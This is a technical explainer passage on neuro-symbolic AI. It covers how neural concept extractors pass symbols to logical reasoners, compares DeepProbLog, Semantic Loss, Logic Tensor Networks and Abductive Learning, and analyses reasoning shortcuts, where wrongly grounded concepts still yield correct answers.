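# Abstractions that neural networks learn for symbolic reasoners, and how to understand their meaning

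## What does a neural module pass to a symbolic reasoner?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines two older kinds of program, neural networks and symbolic programs. A neural network learns from examples how to turn images, sound or text into numbers. A symbolic program is a set of logical rules, a planner or a search procedure that works on discrete symbols in steps a person can follow. In the combined system, the network processes the raw data and passes an abstraction of it to the symbolic program, which does the reasoning. For example, a photograph of a street holds millions of numbers, but the symbolic program may receive only three. The network usually learns these values from data, nobody specifies what each should represent, and it can be hard to work out their meaning afterwards.

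Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the arrangement with a car that has to decide when to stop. A camera on the dashboard takes a picture. A neural network maps the picture to three values, which stand (or ought to stand) for the presence of a red light, a pedestrian and a green light. A rule then settles the action:

stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

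In words, the car stops if and only if a pedestrian, a red light, or both are in view. Each of the three values is a *concept*, a variable (usually discrete) that the network outputs and the symbolic part takes as input. The *concept extractor* is the network that maps the picture to the concepts. The *reasoner*, which Marconato and colleagues call the inference layer, derives the action using its *prior knowledge*, the rules that people wrote for it in advance.

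The extractor usually outputs a probability for each concept rather than a yes or no. For one picture, it might give red light a probability of 0.9, pedestrian 0.2 and green light 0.1. If the reasoner treats the concepts as independent, the probability that neither a red light nor a pedestrian is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. The value for green light does not affect the result because the rule does not include it. Other reasoner designs handle intermediate probabilities differently, but the four designs that Marconato and colleagues compare all give the same answer as ordinary logic when the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination of concepts.

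The car example is a simplified version of a real dataset, BDD-OIA. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Xu, Yang and colleagues selected 22,924 five-second clips of crowded streets from a larger collection of driving video. Online workers marked which of four actions were available to the driver and which of 21 reasons applied, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". The researchers wanted a middle way between end-to-end networks, which go from image to action with no readable step in between, and pipelines, which first detect every object in the scene. Their network output actions and reasons side by side, with no written rule connecting them. Neuro-symbolic researchers later made the reasons an intermediate step between image and action. The version in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*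 (2024) has 21 binary concepts and hand-written rules that derive the four actions from them. For instance, a left turn requires something that permits it, such as a left-turn lane, and nothing that forbids it, such as an obstacle.

### Forms of the interface

Named concepts with probabilities, as in the car example, are the easiest form to imagine. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve et al., 2018) is a programming language built around them. It extends ProbLog, a logic language in which a programmer can attach a probability to a fact ("0.1: burglary"), by letting a neural network supply the probability. The simplest case is the *neural fact*, which *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) writes as nn(m, [x]) :: r(x). Here, network m takes the input x and returns the probability that r is true of x. If r is "pedestrian" and x is a dashcam picture, the result is one of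 the car's three concepts. The logic program then handles the probability like any other, without access to the picture.

Interfaces of this kind vary greatly in size. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, built several with Scallop, another language that connects networks to logic. Eleven concepts were enough to distinguish ten classes of photograph. A task with short spoken words took 144 facts, one for each of 24 speech sounds in each of six positions. When the program had to trace lines between dots in 32-by-32-pixel images, the network output 1,024 facts about dots, one per pixel, and 1,984 about which pixels connect. A person can monitor 11 concepts, but nobody is going to read some 3,000 facts one by one.

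A fact may also concern particular objects instead of the whole picture. A planner for a robot arm needs predicates, which are true-or-false properties such as On(a, b), meaning "block a is on block b". The network has to pick out the blocks before it can supply these predicates. Some systems instead pass a string of bits identified only by their position. Others pass a continuous state, a list of real numbers in which no single number has to correspond to anything a person would recognise. Some pass text in a formal language. One question-answering system turns an English question into a logical query, which a reasoner then runs against a knowledge base.

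That last example comes from a survey by Zhang and Sheng (2024) in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They sorted 191 studies from about a decade by whether a person can read the representation that passes between the two parts, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision. In 74 studies, a person can do essentially neither, and most of these systems pass vectors of numbers. In 110, a person can partly do both, and the systems pass logical expressions, small programs or probability distributions. Three studies fully meet one of the two criteria, and one study fully meets both, with a system that plays text-based games and turns each description into logical facts. The remaining three need no translation because each neuron in their networks corresponds to a piece of a logical formula.

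So about 96% of the studies fall into the two least readable groups. The exact split is less reliable than the general picture, partly because Zhang and Sheng searched only two sites with a few keywords and the border between the groups is debatable. For example, they put an earlier system by Marconato and colleagues in the lowest group, although its network recognises digits, colours and shapes and its rules are explicit formulas. They did so because the concepts come from network weights, which nobody can inspect directly. By that standard the car belongs in the lowest group too, even though its labels are in plain English. This seems a harsh judgement of the interface's form, but it does reflect the fact that a readable word at the interface is no evidence that the network has learned what the word means.

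### Grounding, role and name

The "meaning" of a symbol can be any of three things. Its *grounding* is its link to the world, meaning the inputs or states that activate it. Its *role* is the set of conclusions or plan steps that the reasoner draws from it. Its *name* is its label, along with what a person understands by it. For "red light" in the car, the grounding is the set of images that make that network output high, the role is to make the car stop, and the name is the English phrase "red light".

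Even in this small example, a symbol's name, role and grounding are only loosely connected. "Pedestrian" and "red light" have different names but the same role, because the rule uses each only to stop the car. "Green light" has a name but no role. A bit in a planner can have a role and a grounding but no name until someone studies it and proposes one.

A concept's name has no effect on the system's computation. If we rename the car's concepts G1, G2 and G3, in both the network's outputs and the rule, the car brakes at exactly the same moments as before. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, complained in 1976 that his colleagues forgot this, in a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested that the researcher call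 it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands.

A concept's name can also differ from its grounding for innocent reasons. One of the 11 concepts in the photograph task of Richards and colleagues is "has wheels", and the knowledge base lists aeroplanes as having wheels. But an aeroplane in flight has its wheels retracted, so the network has to turn the concept on for pictures that show no wheels. The name correctly describes the aeroplane, but in these pictures the network must be detecting something other than wheels.

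In a hand-written program the three senses mostly coincide, because one person decides all of them. Someone who writes a program to add two digits, to take the case that Marconato and colleagues use, might introduce ten yes-or-no symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. The programmer names them accordingly, writes the code that sets them, and writes the sum in terms of them. (Nothing guarantees the agreement even here. McDermott was complaining about hand-written programs. But a doubter can read the lines that set the symbol.)

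In a learned system, a person chooses the symbols' names and writes the rules, which determine the symbols' roles. Training determines the grounding, usually from data that contain only the final answers. A network that learns to add two digits may use the ten symbols named for the left digit to represent the right digit, and vice versa. Its sums are still correct, because 4 + 5 equals 5 + 4, even though every symbol has the wrong name. Researchers call a wrong grounding that still gives the right answers on the training data a *reasoning shortcut*. Marconato and colleagues suspect that people overlook this possibility because they are used to logic programming, where a symbol's name normally matches its meaning.

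The worry that symbols might lack a proper connection to the world is much older than these systems. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, never to the things they refer to. The program likewise manipulates tokens by their shape under explicit rules, and any meaning they have is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad proposed a hybrid system that would learn to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input, with neural networks as his candidate for the learning. This would connect the names "horse" and "stripes" to things in the world. "Zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, would then be connected too, and the system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

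Today's neuro-symbolic systems resemble this sketch, with two differences. The network in Harnad's hybrid learns from examples with feedback about their names, such as whether an animal is a horse. The car learns only from "stop" and "go", and the names of its symbols come from outside. Harnad also ruled out a free-standing symbolic module, whereas the car has one, with rules that someone wrote before the network had learned anything. The car's symbols are causally connected to the world, unlike the dictionary's, but they may be connected to the wrong things. Symbols defined in terms of other symbols also inherit their errors. If donkeys activate "horse", the system may well classify a donkey behind a striped fence as a zebra.

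Harnad thought the symbol grounding problem was, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind. He wrote in a footnote that if a program with ungrounded symbols does its job, there is no reason to demand more of it. That is a fair challenge to anyone who worries about the car, but whether it succeeds depends on what the job is.

### What people want from the concepts

For some jobs the grounding hardly matters. Marconato and colleagues accept that a system with wrongly grounded concepts can be perfectly usable where people want only accurate answers that obey the rules. A reasoner that strictly enforces its rule will stop the car whenever the pedestrian symbol is on, whatever turned the symbol on. But this guarantees that the car will stop for actual pedestrians only if they turn on that symbol or another with the same role.

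People who build symbolic interfaces usually want explanations as well as correct answers. Suppose the car's network has learned to turn on "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and to leave "pedestrian" off. When someone steps into the road, the car correctly stops, but its reasoning trace gives a red light as the cause even though there is no red light. An engineer who trusted the trace would draw the wrong conclusion about what the car can see.

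Richards and colleagues rank a system as more interpretable if it has an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached its answer. A neuro-symbolic system passes this test almost by construction, and their own experiment with dots and lines suggests that the test is too easy. The symbolic models were right about 73% of the time, the same as an ordinary network. But when the researchers plotted the dot and path facts over the images, the facts did not match the actual dots and lines. The models had formed a simple circuit in the same region of every image and switched a single dot on and off to signal the answer, so the trace was worthless as an explanation. The researchers could discover this because each fact referred to a definite place in the image, whereas the ordinary network offered nothing comparable to plot. The symbolic models were also more fragile. Small deliberate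 changes to the images destroyed 97 to 99% of their accuracy, compared with 71% for the network. The researchers connect this fragility to the shortcut, which is plausible but not established, because they tested only one task.

Reusing the extractor is riskier, because a bad grounding can then lead to a bad action. Suppose the same faulty extractor is moved from the car to an ambulance, whose rules allow it to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. When a person crosses the road, the extractor outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on. Tests of whether the original car stopped and went correctly would not have revealed this fault, because the two symbols had the same role in its rules. Marconato and colleagues describe how the problem can also grow across tasks. If engineers add a stop-sign concept and a rule that the car must stop at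 stop signs, further training may merge the new concept with the already corrupted "red light", so the next task starts with worse concepts than the last.

The third hope is verification, a mathematical proof that a network has some property. An engineer might want to prove that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. No one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the engineer uses the definition learned by a trained concept extractor, possibly supplied by a third party. A program then translates the networks into logical formulas and checks the property. If the extractor's "pedestrian" output responds to something other than pedestrians, every step of the proof can be correct without the proof establishing anything about people on the road.

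## How are concepts learned when only the answers are labelled?

Marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of pictures is expensive, so engineers usually train these systems on inputs paired only with final answers, such as a dashcam picture and the word "stop". The concept extractor has to learn from these pairs, and like other neural networks, it learns through small corrections to its weights. A *loss* measures how wrong an output is, and the training procedure computes the loss's *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. An ordinary classifier's loss compares its outputs directly with labels, but because the car's concepts have no labels, the loss has to be computed on the action and its gradient passed back through the rule to the extractor.

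Researchers have studied four ways of doing this most closely: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss, Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning.

### Adding up the explanations

DeepProbLog makes the rule part of a probability calculation. Call one complete assignment of values to the concepts a *concept vector*. The probability of an answer y for an input x is the sum of the probabilities of all concept vectors c that entail it under the rules:

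p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that entails y

In the driving example, with "red light" at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2, three combinations entail "stop": a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) and both (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). Their probabilities add up to the 0.92 from earlier. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the concepts are independent, which is itself a limitation, because independent probabilities cannot represent "one of the two, but unclear which".

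Suppose the label is "stop". The loss is −log 0.92, or about 0.083, and training reduces it by raising log p(stop). If r is the probability of a red light and q that of a pedestrian, then p(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q), and the derivatives are:

∂ log p(stop) / ∂r = (1 − q) / p(stop) = 0.8 / 0.92 ≈ 0.87

∂ log p(stop) / ∂q = (1 − r) / p(stop) = 0.1 / 0.92 ≈ 0.11

A small increase in the probability of "red light" therefore raises the probability of "stop" eight times as much as the same increase for "pedestrian". The pedestrian makes a difference only if there is no red light, and the extractor gives that case a probability of just 0.1. The derivatives depend only on the extractor's current outputs and the rule. If the picture shows a person crossing a road with no traffic light, the derivatives are still the same, and training on the label "stop" mostly strengthens "red light".

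*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the correction back to the network's weights. The method multiplies the derivative of the answer with respect to each concept by the derivative of that concept with respect to each weight. A network typically computes a yes-or-no probability p by squashing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1, using a function whose slope is p(1 − p). Multiplying by this slope gives a correction of 0.87 × 0.09 ≈ 0.078 for the "red light" score and 0.11 × 0.16 ≈ 0.017 for the "pedestrian" score. These corrections are in the same ratio as the probabilities themselves, 0.9 to 0.2, so under the label "stop" the more probable concept gets the larger correction.

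The label "go" is far more informative because it follows only when both concepts are absent, so in effect it labels each one directly. It pushes their scores by −0.9 and −0.2. Neither label pushes the score for "green light", whose output drifts as training changes the weights it shares with the other concepts.

*DeepProbLog* computes these derivatives automatically with a *gradient semiring*, a kind of arithmetic that pairs each fact's probability with its derivatives. Adding two pairs adds both parts. Multiplying (a, a′) by (b, b′) gives (ab, ba′ + ab′), which is the product rule. For the car, the program can first rewrite the condition for stopping as "a red light, or else no red light and a pedestrian", so that the two cases don't overlap. "No red light" has probability 0.1 and derivatives (−1, 0) with respect to r and q. "Pedestrian" has probability 0.2 and derivatives (0, 1). Multiplying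 them gives 0.02 and (−0.2, 0.1). Adding "red light", with 0.9 and (1, 0), gives 0.92 and (0.8, 0.1). Dividing the derivatives by 0.92 gives the 0.87 and 0.11 from before.

This indirect signal can work very well. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. With 30,000 training pairs, it got 97% of new sums right, against 93% for an ordinary network that chose among the 19 possible sums. With 300 pairs, it got 67% right against 24%, although its results varied widely between runs. DeepProbLog's extractor had to distinguish only ten digits, whereas the ordinary network had to learn the sums of a hundred combinations. DeepProbLog also added two-digit numbers with 93% accuracy, using the same extractor without further training. Sums of 0 and 18 help with learning because each has only one explanation, like "go" in the car example.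 When the researchers replaced the written sum with a third image, the extractor quickly learned to read every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule.

### The rule as a penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the same sum in a different place. For a logical constraint α and a network whose outputs give each variable i a probability pᵢ, their Semantic Loss is proportional to:

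−log Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) ), summed over every assignment that satisfies α

The first product runs over the variables that are true in the assignment and the second over those that are false. The sum is the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs would satisfy the constraint. Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a short list of axioms and prove that it is the only function that satisfies them, up to a constant factor. Two logically equivalent constraints therefore give the same loss, even if they are written differently.

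An engineer adds this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the network's usual loss. In the car example, a network could output the action as well as the concepts. The usual loss compares the action with its label, while the Semantic Loss penalises concepts that do not entail that label. When the label is "stop", the penalty is again −log 0.92, so the concepts receive the same gradients as in DeepProbLog, scaled by the weight.

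The difference appears after training, when the engineer discards the rule and the car follows the network's own action output. This saves memory and time, but the network can then output "pedestrian" and "go" together. Xu and colleagues tested a network that had to find the shortest path through a four-by-four grid with some edges missing. With ordinary training, 7% of its predictions formed a valid path between the two endpoints. The Semantic Loss raised this to 70%, but the other 30% still broke the constraint.

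The penalty also favours confident outputs, whether or not they are correct. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave a network 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, with the constraint that each image belongs to exactly one class. The penalty made the network more confident about the unlabelled images, which raised accuracy from 78% to 98%. The labelled images had already tied each class to the right digit. The car's concepts have no such labels, so the same penalty can make the extractor confident of the wrong object.

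### Truth by degrees

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these translations of the logical connectives:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- a implies b: 1 − a + ab

When the label is fixed at "stop", the car's rule has the same truth value as "pedestrian or red light", which is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.92. The loss is one minus this value, and the pushes on the two scores are 0.072 and 0.016, almost the same as DeepProbLog's.

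The match depends on how the engineer writes the rule. "Pedestrian or red light" is logically equivalent to "a red light without a pedestrian, a pedestrian without a red light, or both". These three cases have degrees of truth of 0.72, 0.02 and 0.18, as before. But the fuzzy "or" combines them into 0.775 instead of 0.92, because its formula doesn't account for the cases being mutually exclusive. The gradient also changes, so that a small increase in "pedestrian" makes the rule less true and the label "stop" pushes "pedestrian" down. Xu and colleagues found this sensitivity when they tried a fuzzy version of their exactly-one constraint. One way of writing it always came out as 1, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

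To cover a whole training set, Logic Tensor Networks need a fuzzy version of "for all". Badreddine and colleagues take the degree of truth aᵢ for each of n examples and compute:

1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵐ )^(1/m)

The engineer chooses the exponent m. When m = 1, the result is the plain average, and as m grows, it approaches the truth value of the worst example. Raising m therefore reduces the tolerance for outliers and concentrates the correction on the examples that violate the rule most.

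Learning can also stall at certain values of some of these functions. When "and" is computed as the product ab, its derivatives are b and a, so if a rule requires two concepts and the network gives both a value of 0, neither is corrected. Badreddine and colleagues avoid this by shifting each input of "and" slightly away from 0, and they adjust the other operators similarly.

Training searches for the network weights that make the whole knowledge base as true as possible, an objective that *logLTN* (2023) calls maximal satisfiability. Once trained, the system picks the most probable concept vector and then the answer that best satisfies the rules.

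### Working back from the answer

In Abductive Learning, as *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes it, the reasoner lists the concept vectors that entail the correct answer and selects the one most consistent with the network's current output. The network then trains on that vector as if a person had labelled it, so training does not require differentiating through the rules.

If the label is "stop" and the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.3 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the most likely vector has both absent, which entails "go". Of the three vectors that entail "stop", "red light alone" has the highest probability (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), so it becomes the training target. If the picture shows a pedestrian, this target is false. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* points out that only one of the vectors that entail the label is correct for any input, and that the others may mislead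 the network.

With the original values of 0.9 and 0.2, the current reading already entails "stop", so it becomes the target unchanged. The target for "pedestrian" is therefore 0, and its score goes down, whereas DeepProbLog pushed it slightly up. The table shows how one picture labelled "stop" pushes each score when the rule is written as "pedestrian or red light" and the Semantic Loss has a weight of 1.

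| Method | Red light | Pedestrian | Green light | Use of the rules after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | +0.078 | +0.017 | 0 | They determine the probability of each answer |
| Semantic Loss | +0.078 | +0.017 | 0 | None |
| Logic Tensor Networks | +0.072 | +0.016 | 0 | They select the answer that makes them truest |
| Abductive Learning | +0.100 | −0.200 | −0.100 | They derive the answer from the predicted concepts |

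A softer form of Abductive Learning removes most of this difference by keeping every compatible explanation and weighting each by its probability. Gao and Jiang (2026) analyse it in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*. Once the answer is known to be "stop", the probability of a red light rises from 0.9 to 0.9 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978, and that of a pedestrian from 0.2 to about 0.217. These new probabilities become the targets, and each push is the target minus the original probability, which is 0.078 for the red light and 0.017 for the pedestrian. Gao and Jiang show that, in general, this update is the gradient of a rescaled Semantic Loss.

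Gao and Jiang also work out where this feedback leads over many rounds. Their simplified model has yes-or-no concepts and image features that stay fixed during training. They assume that any two explanations compatible with the answers differ in at least two concept labels. Digit sums meet this condition, because changing one digit always changes the sum, but the car example does not, because "red light" and "red light and pedestrian" differ in only one label. Under this assumption, once the network's predictions satisfy all the rules with a probability above one half, further training keeps the favoured explanation, even if it is wrong. Changing the optimiser after that point makes no difference, within limits on the step size. Before that point, seemingly minor choices can affect which explanation the network learns. In their experiments with ordinary end-to-end training, the standard optimisers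 SGD and Adam arrived at different explanations of the same answers. They also prove that training can get stuck on wrong concepts even when only the true explanation satisfies all the rules.

### What exact inference costs

DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss both sum over concept vectors. The full driving dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts, so each picture has 2²¹ (about two million) possible concept vectors, and each further concept doubles that number. Adding up the weights of all the assignments that satisfy a formula is called *weighted model counting*. This problem is #P-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

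Programs often avoid the worst case by *knowledge compilation*, which rewrites the formula once as a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. The earlier rewriting of the car's rule is a very small example. The cases an addition joins must exclude one another, and the parts a multiplication joins must share no variables. One pass through the circuit then gives the probability and another gives the derivatives, each in time proportional to the circuit's size. But the circuit may be enormous, and compilation is provably hard for some constraints.

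For their single-digit sums, Manhaeve and colleagues report an average of 0.01 seconds to prepare the circuit for an example and 0.002 seconds to evaluate the network and circuit. For a simplified poker game, the largest of their programs, these figures were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. The circuit depends on the rules and the answer but not on the picture, so the program can store it. Nineteen circuits, one for each possible sum, serve the entire digit task.

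Scallop, the language that Richards and colleagues used, saves time by keeping only the k most probable proofs of each answer, which also changes what the network learns. The car's answer "stop" has two proofs, one from the red light and one from the pedestrian. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only the red light's proof, so "pedestrian" gets no correction.

Logic Tensor Networks avoid the sum because they evaluate each formula directly on the degrees of truth. Abductive Learning doesn't need a differentiable reasoner, so it can use an ordinary logic solver, but it still has to search the compatible vectors. According to Marconato and colleagues, both methods are more prone than the probabilistic ones to settle on a poor solution that small corrections cannot improve.

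### Why the answer is the only constraint

All four methods reduce to ordinary logic once the extractor is certain of its concepts. If those concepts entail the right answer, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks have no error to correct, and Abductive Learning keeps them as its training target. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) show formally in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that DeepProbLog's training objective is optimal whenever all the probability lies on concept vectors that entail the labels. An extractor that outputs "red light" for every pedestrian meets that condition as fully as a correct one.

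Manhaeve and colleagues saw the effect in a small experiment with pictures of two coins. Two networks each had to pick out one coin and classify it as heads or tails, but the only label was whether the coins showed the same side. Four solutions fit the labels, because the networks can exchange coins and can swap the names "heads" and "tails". Out of 100 training runs, 56 found none of the four, 33 found an unintended one, and 11 found the intended one.

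## Why can a system reason correctly with wrongly grounded concepts?

The two coin networks could both swap "heads" and "tails" because matching coins still match after the swap. The number of wrong groundings like this depends on the task's rules and training data, and for small tasks one can count them before training.

Let g be the true concept values of an input, such as "no red light, pedestrian". The extractor outputs a concept vector c, which may differ from g. The *concept remapping* α is the function from the true vector to the learned one, so α(g) = c. If the extractor is always right, α is the identity, α(g) = g. Write β(c) for the answer that the reasoner derives from c. The system answers correctly whenever:

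β(α(g)) = β(g)

A reasoning shortcut is any remapping other than the identity that satisfies this equation for every g in the training data. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this idea into a count:

shortcuts = (number of remappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The 1 stands for the identity. The count assumes that every input has exactly one true concept vector, that every vector entails exactly one answer, and that the extractor gives the same output for all inputs with the same true vector. It includes only remappings that the network can learn.

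If the car has only the two concepts that its rule uses, "neither" entails "go", and the other three vectors (a red light, a pedestrian, or both) entail "stop". A remapping that fits must map "neither" to itself, but it can map each of the other three vectors to any of those three. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fitting remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut maps all three "stop" vectors to "red light" alone. If we add the unused concept "green light", two vectors entail "go" and six entail "stop", so the number of fitting remappings rises to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. In general, each answer that M vectors entail multiplies the number by M to the power M, provided that every combination occurs in the data and the network can learn any remapping.

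The car has these shortcuts even if its training data contain every combination and every label is correct, because the ambiguity comes from the rule. If the answer were the number 2 × (red light) + (pedestrian), each of the four vectors would have its own answer from 0 to 3, and only the identity mapping would fit.

### Three small tasks

Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two kinds of example: a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. One network reads each image separately, so a remapping assigns a digit to each of the four shapes. The shapes 4 and 5 can stand for any of the ten ordered pairs of digits that add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The shapes 3 and 2 can stand for any of the six pairs that add up to 5, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. So 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the network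 reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Requiring different shapes to get different digits would not help much, since 36 of the 60 assignments already do this.

Two new sums remove all 59 shortcuts, which a million more pictures of the original two sums would leave in place. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to map the shape 5 to 5, and therefore the shape 4 to 4, which leaves six possible assignments. The sum 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to map the shape 3 to 3, and therefore the shape 2 to 2.

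In the second task, no new sums of this kind are available because the training data already contain all four combinations of two bits. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The four possible vectors allow 4⁴ = 256 remappings. The vectors 00 and 11 both have the answer 0, while 01 and 10 both have the answer 1. Each true vector can therefore map to either of two learned vectors, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings fit even this complete data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut reads 10 as 01 and 11 as 00, so the extractor never outputs 10 or 11.

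If the same network reads each bit separately, it can read the bit correctly, invert it, always output 0 or always output 1. The two constant readings fail because they make every XOR 0. Inverting works because flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged. Inversion is therefore the only shortcut left, and more data cannot remove it because the examples already cover every combination of bits.

Researchers call an extractor *disentangled* if each learned concept depends only on that concept's true value. Disentanglement would also remove all 26 of the car's shortcuts. But it is much harder to achieve for a dashcam picture than for digits in separate images, because the picture isn't already divided into a part with traffic lights and a part with pedestrians.

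The third task comes from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026). Four neural outputs, n₀ to n₃, should stand for the digits 0 to 3 in that order. The rules require only that n₀ + n₃ = 3, that n₁ + n₂ = 3, and that the four digits differ. The pairs that add up to 3 are {0, 3} and {1, 2}. Either pair can go to n₀ and n₃, and each pair can go in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings satisfy the rules. One is the intended mapping, and the other seven are shortcuts.

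If n₁ is now fixed to 1, then n₂ must be 2, and n₀ and n₃ must be 0 and 3 in either order, so two mappings remain. Takemura and colleagues give the number as four in their introduction but count two when they work through the example later. Four would be correct if outputs could share a digit, because fixing n₁ would then leave four of 16 valid mappings. Fixing n₀ as well leaves only one mapping. A single label is not enough because the two equations share no outputs, so the order of one pair does not affect the order of the other.

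Testing whether any two concepts can be swapped without breaking a rule can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues prove that no such swap exists in a task without shortcuts, but that there may be none in a task with shortcuts either. In their counterexample, three outputs should be 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The mappings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules, so the last two are shortcuts. The test misses both because swapping two digits in any of the three mappings breaks a rule.

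### What the theorems guarantee

The count covers only extractors that give all the probability to one concept vector. An extractor can also split probability between several. Whenever a pedestrian appears, for example, it might give "red light alone" and "pedestrian alone" a probability of one half each. Both lead to "stop", so the probability of "stop" is still 1 and the prediction is just as accurate. If two remappings fit the data, so do infinitely many mixtures of them, although DeepProbLog's independent probabilities cannot express all of these mixtures.

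Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under one further condition, ruling out the countable kind is enough. As Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem, if the assumptions behind the count hold, the count is zero, and the reasoner satisfies a condition called *extremality*, then every system that fits the answers as well as possible has learned the true concepts for all inputs of the kind it trained on. This makes the concepts *identifiable*, meaning that the rules and data determine them uniquely.

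Extremality concerns two concept vectors c and c′ that lead to different answers. Give c the probability λ and c′ the probability 1 − λ, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. If top(·) is the probability that the reasoner gives to its most probable answer, the condition is:

top(mixture of c and c′) < the larger of top(c) and top(c′)

If an adder assigns a probability of 1 to the digits 0 and 1, it gives the sum 1 a probability of 1, and the same holds for the digits 0 and 2 and the sum 2. If it splits its probability evenly between these two pairs of digits, each sum gets only 0.5. Hedging between different answers therefore always lowers the probability of the top answer. If it didn't, a system could fit the answers perfectly while spreading its probability over several concept vectors, even though the count was zero. DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss satisfy the condition, and so do Logic Tensor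 Networks with the standard families of fuzzy operators.

The theorem describes the best possible fit to unlimited data, which real training may not reach. So it doesn't contradict Gao and Jiang's proof that training can get stuck on wrong concepts even when only the true explanation fits the data.

When the count is not zero, the concepts can be arbitrarily wrong. Yang and colleagues proved this in 2024 using a quantity they call *knowledge complexity*. For each answer, they count the concept vectors that the rules exclude, then average these counts over the answers in the data. The maximum is the total number of vectors minus one, reached when every answer leaves exactly one vector. In the two-concept car, "go" excludes three of the four vectors and "stop" excludes one. If both answers are equally common, the complexity is 2, which is below the maximum of 3. In Marconato and colleagues'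 version of the theorem, whenever the complexity is below the maximum and the network can learn any function, some extractor has zero loss on the answers and an unboundedly large loss on the concepts.

An unbounded concept loss is less alarming than it sounds. The loss is −log of the probability that the extractor gives to the true vector, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An extractor that is certain that each pedestrian is a red light already has an infinite loss. The theorem also shows only that such an extractor exists, and training may never find it. The theorem does, however, rule out any general guarantee that accurate answers keep the concept loss below some limit.

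A better guarantee is possible when a single network reads each of the k parts of an input separately. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth studied such systems in 2023. They call a reasoner *k-unambiguous* if k copies of one value never give the same answer as k copies of a different value. Adding two digits meets this condition because c + c is different for every digit c. The XOR of two bits fails it because 00 and 11 both give 0, but the XOR of three bits meets it because 000 gives 0 and 111 gives 1.

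If the condition holds and wrong answers become rare, the proportion of wrong concepts is at most a constant times the k-th root of the proportion of wrong answers. To see where the root comes from, suppose the network misreads the digit c as c′ with probability r. If it sees two separate images of c, it misreads both with probability r², and then the sum is wrong. A low rate of wrong sums therefore implies a low r², and so a low r. But the guarantee is fairly weak. With two digits, a 1% error rate on sums allows an error rate of about 10% on digits, depending on the constant. The theorem also requires a number of training examples that grows at least as fast as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the acceptable error rate for concepts. If the condition fails, a network can get every answer right and every concept wrong, like the network that inverts both XOR bits.

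This argument relies on inputs that contain the same digit twice. The task with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 has no such inputs, so it has 59 shortcuts even though addition is 2-unambiguous.

### Checking a task before training

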